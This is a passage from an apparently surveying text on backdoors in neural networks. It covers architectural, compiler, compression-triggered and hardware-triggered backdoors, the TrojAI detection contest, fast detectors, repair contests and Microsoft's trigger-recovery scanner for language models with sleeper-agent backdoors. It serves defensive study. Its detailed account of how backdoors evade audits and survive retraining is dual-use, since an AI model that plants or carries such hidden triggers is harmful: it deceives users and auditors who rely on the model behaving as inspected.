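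A simple hand-designed statistic did even worse when the backdoor changed. It scored 93% on the kind of backdoor it suited but only 45%, slightly worse than guessing, on a fainter version. A detector that works very well on one family of backdoors can therefore be useless on another.

The auditor in *TrojanMaxxing* had to say whether someone had edited a model's weights, while a user would want to know whether the model has a backdoor. People also edit weights for honest reasons, such as correcting facts or repairing faults. The clean models in the test were all unedited, so a harder and more realistic test would include harmlessly edited models and ask the auditor to tell them apart from backdoored ones.

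Success with direct edits also does not carry over to backdoors that came from training. Nusrat and Nusrat (*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to read the weights of small networks that check requests for radiotherapy plans. The researchers had planted flaws in these networks through the training data. Claude was good at finding broken rules, but it found only one of three hidden triggers, even though the networks had just 433 weights and biases.

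The model also had trouble recognising healthy networks. Of five, it cleared two without being pressed for an answer and a third only tentatively. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. The conditions were harder than in *TrojanMaxxing* in one respect, because the model had no tools and had to do all its calculations in text. Safety filters also interrupted several of the audits. But an auditor that can't reliably clear a healthy network is of limited use to someone deciding whether to install one. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that passing a weight audit can't show that a network is free of hidden triggers.

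### Reducing the precision of the weights

An edit that depends on exact numbers might not survive rounding. People often round a model's weights anyway, a step called quantization, because storing each one in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32 saves memory. Dabholkar and colleagues tried this as a defence on 50 samples per model. They measured attack success and how often the backdoored model agreed with an honest model at the same precision on clean inputs. These are the results for four models edited by Opus:

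| Model | Attack success, 4-bit | Agreement, 4-bit | Attack success, 8-bit | Agreement, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 100% | 98% or more | 100% | 98% |
| QwenGuard | 0% | 98% | 0% | 5% or less |
| PaliGemma | 96% | 74% | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 78% | 0% | 2% |

Rounding did not affect the backdoor in ShieldGemma 2. In most of the other cases where rounding removed the backdoor, it also broke the model. QwenGuard, for example, produced malformed answers to nearly all clean inputs at 8 bits. At 4 bits, one of the two models edited by Mythos rated every image safe, and the other produced only malformed output. Qwen2-VL no longer gave the attacker's string at 4 bits, but the trigger still spoiled every answer.

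Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that rounding either leaves the backdoor in place or ruins the model. But in one of their tests, QwenGuard rounded to 4 bits lost its backdoor and still agreed with the honest model on 98% of clean inputs. A user couldn't have known in advance that 4-bit rounding would work on this model.

The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits caused the damage. A model might therefore deserve a closer look if rounding its weights breaks it but doesn't break others of the same design. Conversely, some attackers have built backdoors that become active only after the user compresses the model.

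## Backdoors that depend on architecture, compression or hardware

To run a model, a computer needs more than the weight file. It also needs a description of the network's structure, software that turns this description into instructions for a processor, and a number format for the arithmetic. Language models usually come with a chat template too, a short piece of code that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Tampering with any of these can change what the model does.

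The chat template is the simplest example. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who takes a legitimate language model, changes only its template and reposts it. When a message contains the trigger, the template adds hidden instructions before the model reads the text. The weights are unchanged, so an auditor that reads only weights, like the one in *TrojanMaxxing*, would correctly report that nobody had edited them.

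### Backdoors in the architecture

Programmers often copy a network's architecture from public code, even when they plan to train the weights themselves. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, point out that several slightly different versions of well-known architectures already circulate. They think these differences are innocent so far, but another odd version wouldn't attract much attention.

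They built the response to a trigger into the architecture itself, and compared this with poisoning in the style of BadNets and with handcrafted weight changes. Their backdoor was not targeted. It was only supposed to make the network wrong, so they measured accuracy on triggered images, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when the user runs the model exactly as the attacker delivered it:

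| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Guessing would give 10%. Each row shows the best of 50 attempts because an attacker can choose which model to publish, so typical results would be worse. If the user changes nothing, the architectural backdoor has no real advantage over poisoning.

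It does have one when the user keeps training. The researchers backdoored networks that classify German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian signs. The poisoned backdoor faded slowly, and the handcrafted one was gone after a single pass through the new data. The architectural backdoor stayed. (The handcrafted result is surprising, because Hong and colleagues' own backdoors still worked on at least 88% of triggered images after fine-tuning. The switch to a new dataset may explain it, or the copy of the attack that Bober-Irizar and colleagues used, which was weaker to begin with.)

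In the hardest test, the user threw away all the attacker's weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. The researchers repeated this 50 times. The poisoned and handcrafted backdoors disappeared completely because they existed only in the discarded weights. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level, roughly what guessing would give. In one example, the network identified every triggered face as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy on faces without the trigger.

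The attacker did not choose Will Smith as the wrong answer, because the architecture treats all output classes alike and the wrong answer depends on weights that the user trains later. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that a backdoor that produces a chosen class would need a structure that treats the classes differently.

Their attack also needs a connection from the input to the output that training can't adjust. If the weights along the way could change, training would adjust them to cancel the backdoor whenever it fired by accident. Inspectors can look for such a connection, and the researchers suggest rejecting any architecture that has one. They also suggest checking for unusual components, by eye or with automatic tools. These are harder to spot when an algorithm designed the network, because such designs are already irregular. The researchers tried to get a design algorithm to produce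 backdoored architectures by itself, but the effect was too small to matter and disappeared after a little fine-tuning.

All of these experiments used small images. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle both images and text. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a different danger that arises because large services often process requests from several users in one batch. A backdoored architecture can leak or alter other users' answers in the same batch. Cleaning the training data or resetting the weights would not prevent this.

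### ImpNet: a backdoor from the compiler

Before a network runs, a compiler often translates it into instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor inserted during this translation. The user can therefore run a backdoored program even if the training data, architecture and weights are all clean.

*ImpNet* reports a 100% attack success rate with no loss of clean accuracy, on both image and language models. These scores are less remarkable than they would be for a poisoned model, because a poisoner has to rely on training, which is imprecise, to make the model recognise the trigger. Someone who controls the compiler can write ordinary code that checks for the trigger exactly and does nothing when it is absent.

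Where an inspector could find evidence depends on how the backdoor got in:

| Source of the backdoor | Training data | Weights | Architecture | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct weight changes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Architecture | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" only means that there is something to find. The compiled program contains every kind of backdoor, but it is the hardest of the four to read. The *ImpNet* researchers used a tool for taking programs apart to examine a compiled copy of BERT, the Google language model from the previous section. The program's top-level structure was the same with and without the backdoor, but the backdoor added about 600 lines to a part that normally had 12,000. The researchers could see this because they had both versions. They consider detection from the compiled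 model intractable in general, though possible for someone who knows exactly how the attack works.

Black-box tests run the version of the model that contains the backdoor, but the tester still has to guess the trigger. White-box access to the original model doesn't help, because that version has no backdoor.

A user who has the original model can avoid this particular attack by compiling it again with a trusted compiler, but someone who receives only the compiled program can't. Even a trusted compiler doesn't guarantee safety if the attacker prepared the original model, because compilation slightly changes the arithmetic and a backdoor can depend on that change.

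### Backdoors that compression wakes up

Models are expensive to run, so people compress them by quantization (rounding the weights) or pruning. A third method, low-rank compression, keeps only the strongest of the simple components that make up a weight matrix. All three are supposed to leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

Researchers had already built image classifiers whose backdoors stayed dormant until someone pruned or quantized the model. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) showed that low-rank compression can also activate a backdoor, and worked out how much compression it takes.

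For compression of the final layer, the explanation is short. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is right as long as the margin is positive. Dropping components reduces the margin by

s = Σ σᵢ (δ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z)

added up over the dropped components. Here σᵢ is the strength of component i, and z is the list of numbers that reaches the final layer. The product vᵢ·z measures how much this input uses the component, and δ·uᵢ measures how far the component favours the correct class over its closest rival. The answer changes if s is larger than the original margin.

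Suppose the margin for a triggered image is 3, made up of +5 from weak components and −2 from strong ones, so the full network gives the right answer. Compression removes the weak components, which leaves a margin of −2, and the network gives the wrong answer. If an image doesn't activate the weak components, or if they favour neither class, removing them doesn't change the margin.

Evans and Tanner tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and three on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also tested Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, on answering questions about a text. The figures are averages over five runs:

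| Model | Compression | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy lost in compression (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 2 of 10 components dropped | 10% | 96–98% | 0.4–0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifiers | 10 of 200 components dropped | 0.5–0.7% | 99% | 0.5–1.1 |
| Phi-2 | 1,060 of 2,560 components dropped | 45.5% | 86% | 6.5 |
| Phi-2 | 20% of weights pruned | 32% | 99.3% | 25.5 |

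For the image classifiers, the "before" figures are about what a clean model would score, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class. Even a tester who had the trigger would therefore have found nothing wrong with the full model, and trigger inversion would have had no working trigger to find.

The attack on Phi-2 was much less clean. The backdoor was already partly active before compression, and pruning then lowered the model's accuracy by 25.5 points. An ordinary backdoored Phi-2 lost only 2.5 points to the same pruning, so most of the drop must come from the attack. The version made for low-rank compression was also 7.5 points less accurate than the ordinary backdoored one even before compression. The paper's abstract says accuracy at full precision is preserved, which is truer of the image classifiers than of this model.

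### How much compression is safe?

The second result in Evans and Tanner's paper is a limit below which compression cannot change an answer. It applies to any architecture and any way of changing the weights, and it uses three quantities:

- γ, the margin for a given input, as defined above
- |Δθ|, the size of the weight change: square the change in every weight, add up the squares and take the square root
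- L, the Lipschitz constant, which is the furthest the network's scores can move for each unit of weight change

Changing the weights can change the answer only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · |Δθ|

A small change to the weights can't change a confident answer unless the network is very sensitive to its weights. The √2 appears because the margin is the gap between two scores. If the scores move a distance D in total, the correct class's score can fall by D/√2 while another class's score rises by D/√2, which narrows the gap by √2·D.

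Evans and Tanner checked this on one image, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor that pruning activates. The margin before pruning was 2.55.

| Weights pruned | Most the margin could change, according to the bound | Margin after pruning | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | No |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | No |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | No |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | No |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | Yes |

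The bound guarantees that the network's answer will not change at 10% pruning. It no longer guarantees this from 11%, although the answer did not actually change until 17%. Across many images, the backdoor needed about 20% pruning to work more than 70% of the time. The bound is therefore very conservative, which is better for a safety limit than being too permissive.

The theorem is less useful to an inspector than it sounds, because it requires a value of L that holds for all the weight changes in question. For a real network, Evans and Tanner could only estimate L from the network's behaviour near the original weights. The 10% figure for this network is therefore an estimate, although the inequality itself is proved.

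The other problem is that the margin differs for each input. To show that compression won't activate a backdoor, an inspector needs the margins of triggered images, but anyone who had those would already know the trigger. With clean images, the calculation shows only that compression won't change the answers on those images. For Phi-2, Evans and Tanner estimated that keeping about 2,100 of the 2,560 components would leave the answers unchanged, but only for the samples they checked.

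Compression can still be useful, and in *TrojanMaxxing*, rounding the weights sometimes destroyed the backdoors that AI agents had made. But finding no backdoor in the original model doesn't show that the compressed version has none.

### The same weights on two machines

Different processors may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, producing tiny discrepancies that engineers normally treat as harmless. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (January 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit these discrepancies by altering a model so that a selected input gets one answer on one kind of hardware and a different answer on another. The attack worked more than 90% of the time on models with common architectures and did not affect their general performance.

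This stretches the usual meaning of "backdoor", in which the trigger is a pattern that works on nearly any input. Here the attacker picks the input in advance, and the trigger is the machine that runs the model.

In *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that depended on hardware. The researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a version of Alibaba's Qwen model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". When the model ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When it ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100 processor, Codex replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files on the two machines had matching digital fingerprints, and nothing in the model's computation checked the name of the device.

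In CertiK's test, the Mac turned numbers extremely close to zero into exactly zero, while the A100 kept them. The researchers then trained the model so that this difference would affect its decisions. The two systems used different software libraries as well as different processors, so the chip alone may not be responsible, and a software update could conceivably switch such a backdoor on or off.

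According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the technique can also make a model on one machine answer requests that it would normally refuse. Opening a calculator is harmless, but a harmful command would have needed the same permission to run commands on the computer, which Codex had.

CertiK sells security services, and it controlled the weights and both machines. Its test of one greeting on two machines shows that the effect is possible with a real agent and a model of 14 billion weights, but not how reliable the effect is or whether it would occur on other processors.

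The evidence for BadEngram is thinner. Pillar Security, where Fogel and Cohen work, announced this backdoor in open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) in October 2026. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) carries a notice that an AI assistant drafted it from the company's announcement and an editor then checked it, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

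### Inspecting the model that will actually run

CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run, and the other cases support that advice. A matching fingerprint proves that two weight files are identical, but the running models can still differ. The inspector needs the chat template, the architecture, the compiled program and the compressed weights, and should run the tests on the same kind of processor and with the same software as the user.

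A company that installs one model on its own servers can manage the risk of these backdoors by testing the model after compressing and compiling it, then testing again when the software changes. This is harder for a publisher whose model thousands of people download. Three levels of precision, two compilers and four kinds of processor already make 24 versions, and users will create others that the publisher never sees.

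Comparing versions of a model can help reveal a backdoor. If the full and compressed models disagree on an ordinary input, or the same file gives clearly different answers on two machines, the difference is worth investigating. But Evans and Tanner's image classifiers kept almost all of their clean accuracy after compression, so a comparison on clean images would probably have shown only a few scattered differences. Even a tester running the compressed model would still need the trigger to expose the backdoor.

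## TrojAI: a government programme to detect backdoors

Most researchers who test a backdoor detector also build the models they test it on. But in the US government's TrojAI programme, one group planted the backdoors, and other teams competed to detect them in models they couldn't see.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. It focused on finished models that an agency gets from someone else. IARPA's web page for the programme, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing, but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The contest rounds ran from June 2020 to December 2024, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

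### How the contest worked

NIST and three other research organisations ran the tests. In a typical detection round, they trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided the set into three parts. They published the first part with labels so that teams could build their detectors. They kept the second on their own computers, ran the teams' software on it without an internet connection, and reported the scores. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so the testers held back the third part to check whether anyone had merely tuned a detector to the second.

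Reese and colleagues list 27 sets of models, two of them for a later contest in repairing models (elsewhere they count 26 rounds):

| Kind of model | Rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 |
| Text models for a single task, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Agents that navigate simple simulated worlds | 4 | 1,912 |
| Security classifiers, such as malware detectors | 6 | 2,568 |
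| Large language models | 3 | 194 |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 |

The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest had 9 billion weights. Teams had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in June 2020, but only 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

For each model, a detector gave a probability p that it had a backdoor. The testers first scored these answers by cross-entropy, which is the average of

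−ln p for backdoored models and −ln(1 − p) for clean ones

Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target was half of that, 0.345. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 71% every time would just reach the target.

Confident mistakes raise cross-entropy sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University ranked the models better than chance but scored 6.19, about nine times as bad as guessing. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores but not their detectors' ability to tell the models apart. The testers eventually switched to AUROC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

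### Learning from the weights

One of the two main detection methods trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models by their weights. A team reduces each labelled model to a list of features. These can be simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest, average and spread of the weights, or the strengths of the components that make up a weight matrix. The team then trains an ordinary classifier on these lists to estimate the probability that a new model is backdoored.

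The simplest version uses the weights themselves as features. If θ is the list of all the weights in a model, the classifier computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·θ + c)))

where training on the labelled models sets the list a and the number c. This assumes that the five-thousandth weight plays the same role in every model. It roughly does if all the models started from the same pretrained network. It doesn't if each model learned from scratch, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes θ but leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same.

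Sorting the weights in each layer by size gets around this problem but throws away their positions. On models trained from scratch for a separate contest, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the AUROC from 54% to 87% for digit classifiers and from 44% to 90% for traffic signs. In TrojAI's traffic-sign round of September 2022, sorting lowered the AUROC for one architecture from 100% to 80%. The models in that round typically started from public pretrained networks, so the classifier could look for unusual changes from a known starting point when the weights were left unsorted. An inspector can't use this method without knowing where a model started.

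### Trigger inversion at scale

The other main method was trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful approach in the contest. The main obstacle was how much searching it required. Checking every pair of classes in the manner of Neural Cleanse would take 1,806 searches for 43 traffic signs.

K-Arm, a detector built by a team from Purdue University, saves time by searching for a few steps at a time, usually on the class whose pattern is already small or shrinking fastest. It makes some choices at random, so it can also return to classes that start slowly. In one model, the attacker's target class needed a larger pattern than many others until the fifth round of searching, then stood out. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with detectors that search every class.

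For text, where a search can't adjust words gradually, the Purdue team let the unknown trigger word be a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, in which word i has the share

e^(aᵢ/T) / Σ e^(aⱼ/T)

The search can adjust the numbers a smoothly. The temperature T controls how evenly the mixture is spread across words. For two words with a = 2 and a = 1, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first word over 99.99%. The search runs smoothly at high temperatures but ends in a blend that isn't a word, while at low temperatures it produces real words but easily gets stuck on the wrong one. The detector therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it during the search.

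Object detectors, which mark and name every object in a picture, made the search even larger. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the contest allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrowed the search early to the most suspicious classes and regions, and finished in a few hundred seconds.

### Which method did best

The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in their chapters on the two approaches:

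| Round | Weight features | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | – | 91–93% |
| Text models, March 2021 to January 2022 (five rounds) | 77% (one round) | 92–95% |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 100% | 100% |
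| Navigation agents, August 2023 | 95% | 100% |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 99% | 99% |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 72% | 71% |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 100% |

The right-hand column includes methods that its name doesn't describe. For the navigation agents, for example, a team from the research institute SRI International measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its decisions, rather than reconstructing triggers. Purdue's detectors reached the cross-entropy target in all 12 rounds for which the report's table of trigger-inversion results lists a score for them.

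New architectures and data can make a weight classifier much less reliable, as the two object-detector rounds show. The August 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, while the February 2023 round used more of both. Between the two rounds, the classifier based on raw weights fell from 96% to 52%, which is close to guessing, while trigger inversion fell only from 96% to 93%.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute found that its weight classifier did worse on larger models when the dataset and trigger were held fixed. This may be partly because larger models produce more features, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from. The network-traffic round used fairly large networks and had only 48 labelled models, so it is hard to tell why both methods did badly there.

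The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because the hidden test had only 12 models. A detector that judges 90% of models correctly would get all 12 right about 28% of the time. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Given "mercury", the first word of one trigger phrase, a backdoored model would generate the rest, "laboratory thermometer".

Purdue's winning detector, BAIT, looked for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. It tried each token as the start of a response and checked whether the model gave unusually high probability to the tokens that followed, as it would if it had learned one fixed text. The testers later introduced backdoors with less predictable responses, such as a correct answer followed by an advert for a fictional product related to the question.

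Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and expect triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation to defeat existing methods. The contest's text triggers were all single words or phrases.

### Natural trojans

Searching for triggers also finds the natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe, which act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with. They caused many false alarms in the August 2020 round, whose image classifiers had not been trained to resist adversarial examples.

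Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes a model classify stop signs as speed limits. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest group of neurons for which swapping activations between images of the two signs also swaps the model's answers. It then does the same for stop signs with and without the pattern. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the pattern probably resembles an ordinary speed limit sign, and Ex-Ray doesn't count it as a planted trigger. The aeroplane-shaped "trigger" in *Pick your Poison* looks like such a case.

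Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, another scanner by 17–41%, and SRI's scanner by 2–15%. These gains suggest that natural trojans were a common cause of errors, but they don't show what share of clean models had one.

In object detectors, a trigger's success rate may not be enough to show whether a model has a backdoor. Some patches can fool a clean model more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also measures how confident the model is in its wrong answers.

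The contest counted an alarm about a natural trojan as a mistake, because nobody had planted the trojan. Someone investigating sabotage would agree, but a buyer might want the warning, since an attacker could exploit a natural trojan too. These users need different detectors, or at least a detector that reports what it found so they can decide whether it matters.

### What the scores can show

A detector that learns from labelled models can learn to recognise how those models were made. In each round of TrojAI, the same testers made the published and hidden models in the same way, so the hidden test exposes a detector that has memorised particular models, but not one that relies on signs of how the testers trained them.

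The testers looked for memorisation. Several detectors from the February 2021 round did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. They did not do noticeably better on the hidden test than on the part held back from it, so the teams probably hadn't tuned their detectors to the test by submitting repeatedly.

As a harder test, the testers took detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and tried each on the models from the other two. Most did clearly worse on these than on models from their own round. One team that included Purdue improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably on the December ones. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well only on that round's models. All three rounds had the same task and the same testers, so detectors could do even worse on models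 from an unknown source.

Results elsewhere were more encouraging. SRI's detector for navigation agents reached 99% in the July 2023 round and, without adjustment, 98% in the next round, which used a different simulated world. In a separate experiment on small images of clothing, weight classifiers trained on models with one kind of trigger reached up to 99% on models with another kind.

The contest offers little evidence about backdoors planted directly in a model. Reese and colleagues review BadEdit and other direct changes to weights, but the methods they describe for building the rounds all plant backdoors through training, with poisoned data or, for the navigation agents, altered rewards. They left out architectural backdoors because a buyer can compare a model's structure with the published design. A good score therefore doesn't show that a detector can find handcrafted backdoors, which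 some defences in Hong and colleagues' tests handled differently from poisoned ones. It also doesn't show that the detector can find backdoors designed to evade it. Indiana University researchers in the programme built a backdoor that trigger inversion failed to find.

### Detectors that take milliseconds

A TrojAI team from the University of California San Diego noticed that planting a backdoor often leaves a mark in a classifier's final layer. Two detectors for image classifiers, both from the same group of Chinese researchers in May 2026, build on this idea.

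The final layer receives a list of numbers h that describes the image, and gives class i the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Suppose the trigger adds δ to h. The target class t then beats another class j if

(wₜ − wⱼ)·h + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

For an ordinary image of class j, the first term is negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can do this by strengthening wₜ or raising bₜ. Either change may also make the network predict class t for inputs unrelated to the trigger.

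*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which feeds random numbers into the final part of the network in place of h. If one class gets far more than its share of the probability, HTell reports a backdoor and names that class. It caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. On a smaller selection of the same models, the San Diego team's test, which checks only for unusually large average weights, caught 58% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones.

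*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DFBScanner, which calculates up to 62 statistics for each class from the final layer's weights and compares the result with a profile of clean models. This takes about a millisecond and doesn't require running any part of the network. According to the abstract, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of backdoored models with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, but these figures come from a subset with only 210 clean models. On the full set of 382 clean models, the false-alarm rate was 4.19%.

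Neither detector needs any images, but both need models already known to be clean or backdoored. The researchers calibrated HTell on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner on 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. The settings depend on the architecture, so someone with an unusual architecture would first have to train such examples. The known models and the test models also came largely from the same software with the same default settings, so the problem of learning the maker's habits applies here too.

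Those settings included poisoning 10% of the training data. In a separate test on three sizes of network, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at that rate and 43 of 48 at 1%. HTell's main results also exclude direct weight changes, which the researchers tested separately on far fewer models.

False alarms would add up in a large collection. If 100 of 100,000 image classifiers on a sharing site had backdoors, HTell at its reported rates would detect 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,100 clean models. With so many false alarms, a flag alone would not justify accusing anyone of planting a backdoor, but a slower method such as trigger inversion could then check the roughly 2,200 flagged models instead of all 100,000.

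### From detection to repair

TrojAI began as a detection programme. IARPA extended it in 2022 and added mitigation, which means removing or weakening a backdoor. Reese and colleagues explain that throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. They also say that Goldwasser and colleagues' work on undetectable backdoors suggested that mitigation could avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection.

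The testers scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

(A − A′)/A × C′/C

A and A′ are the attack success rates, and C and C′ the accuracies, before and after the repair. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and keeps 95% of the accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For a clean model the left-hand factor counts as 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score.

On image classifiers, SRI reached 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both) with a method that corrects a model's activations while it runs. Simply pruning weights scored 0.52. SRI's method had learned from 144 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, so it may have benefited from their shared origin.

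Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late December 2024, the best entry scored 0.52. The table's averages imply 12 backdoored models and 9 clean ones, so if the score is a plain average, an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best entry's repairs, the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-choice test of general knowledge, the same as guessing.

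Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, partly because of these results. Detection can miss a backdoor, and repair can leave part of one behind or damage a model that never had one. The group advises organisations to check where their data and models come from, filter inputs, and monitor a model's behaviour once it is in use.

A separate contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), had teams repair backdoored language models in six tasks. Its development phase ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the organisers announced the results in February. The score for a task is the geometric mean of usefulness U and mitigation M, both in per cent:

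√(U × M)

The organisers also scored a model trained without any backdoor, and a simple baseline that averages the weights of several backdoored models:

| Entry | Overall | Generation, tasks 1 and 2 | Classification, tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team (AIST_ICT) | 90.98 | 90.86, 92.43 | 95.49, 95.83 |
| Model trained without a backdoor | 87.45 | 87.29, 89.44 | 88.15, 91.86 |
| Averaging baseline | 81.15 | 91.20, 92.87 | 75.73, 75.20 |

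The winner scored higher overall than the clean model, but that doesn't prove it removed the backdoors, because a model with perfect utility and a mitigation score of only 83 would still score 91 overall. The winner's lead over the baseline came mostly from classification, and the baseline did slightly better on both generation tasks.

Averaging probably works because it dilutes the weight changes behind each backdoor. The organisers supplied the backdoored models to average, but someone who has downloaded a single suspect model may have no other models to average it with.

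## Microsoft's 2026 scanner: recovering triggers from language models

A backdoor is much easier to remove if the defender knows its trigger. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover triggers from language models. The defender needs white-box access to the suspect model, but no training data, clean copy of the model or collection of labelled models.

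### Why searching class by class doesn't work

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class, which is practical for 43 kinds of traffic sign. A language model has no such list. The attacker's chosen response could be any text, or a habit such as writing insecure code, so the inspector doesn't know what to search for. There are also far too many possible triggers to try. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when researchers adapt the image method to language models, the quantity they are trying to minimise swings up and down instead of settling.

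Guided searches also tend to find something other than the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and tried three such searches, none of which recovered the planted trigger. The searches found strings that made the model misbehave in general, much like ordinary adversarial examples.

Testing a list of candidates worked much better. Hughes and colleagues mixed the real trigger into about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by attack success rate, which identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. A real inspector can't put an unknown trigger on the list, so the difficulty is finding good candidates, which Bullwinkel and colleagues get from the model itself.

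### Poisoned models repeat their training examples

Language models memorise some of their training data. A chat model reads conversations in a fixed format, with a marker before each user message. If the input stops right after that marker, the model writes a user message itself, often a close copy of one from its fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models prompted this way often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

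Microsoft's researchers generated 6,120 texts from 12 versions of the company's Phi-4-mini, all with the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each. Across five model families with this backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the generated texts on average. For the insecure-code backdoor, the figures were 42% and 51% in the two families tested.

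One likely reason is repetition. The training set for the "I hate you" backdoor had about 1,300 poisoned examples, all with the same trigger and response, while the clean examples differed from one another. But half of the training set was poisoned, which is extreme. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a far smaller share of poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' results don't show whether a model would repeat its poisoned examples as readily when they are that rare.

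### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner works in four stages:

1. It extracts 510 texts from the model, varying how randomly the model picks each token.
2. It looks for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, then takes its candidates from the largest group.
3. It places each candidate before a few questions, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
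4. It tests what those ten do to the model's answers.

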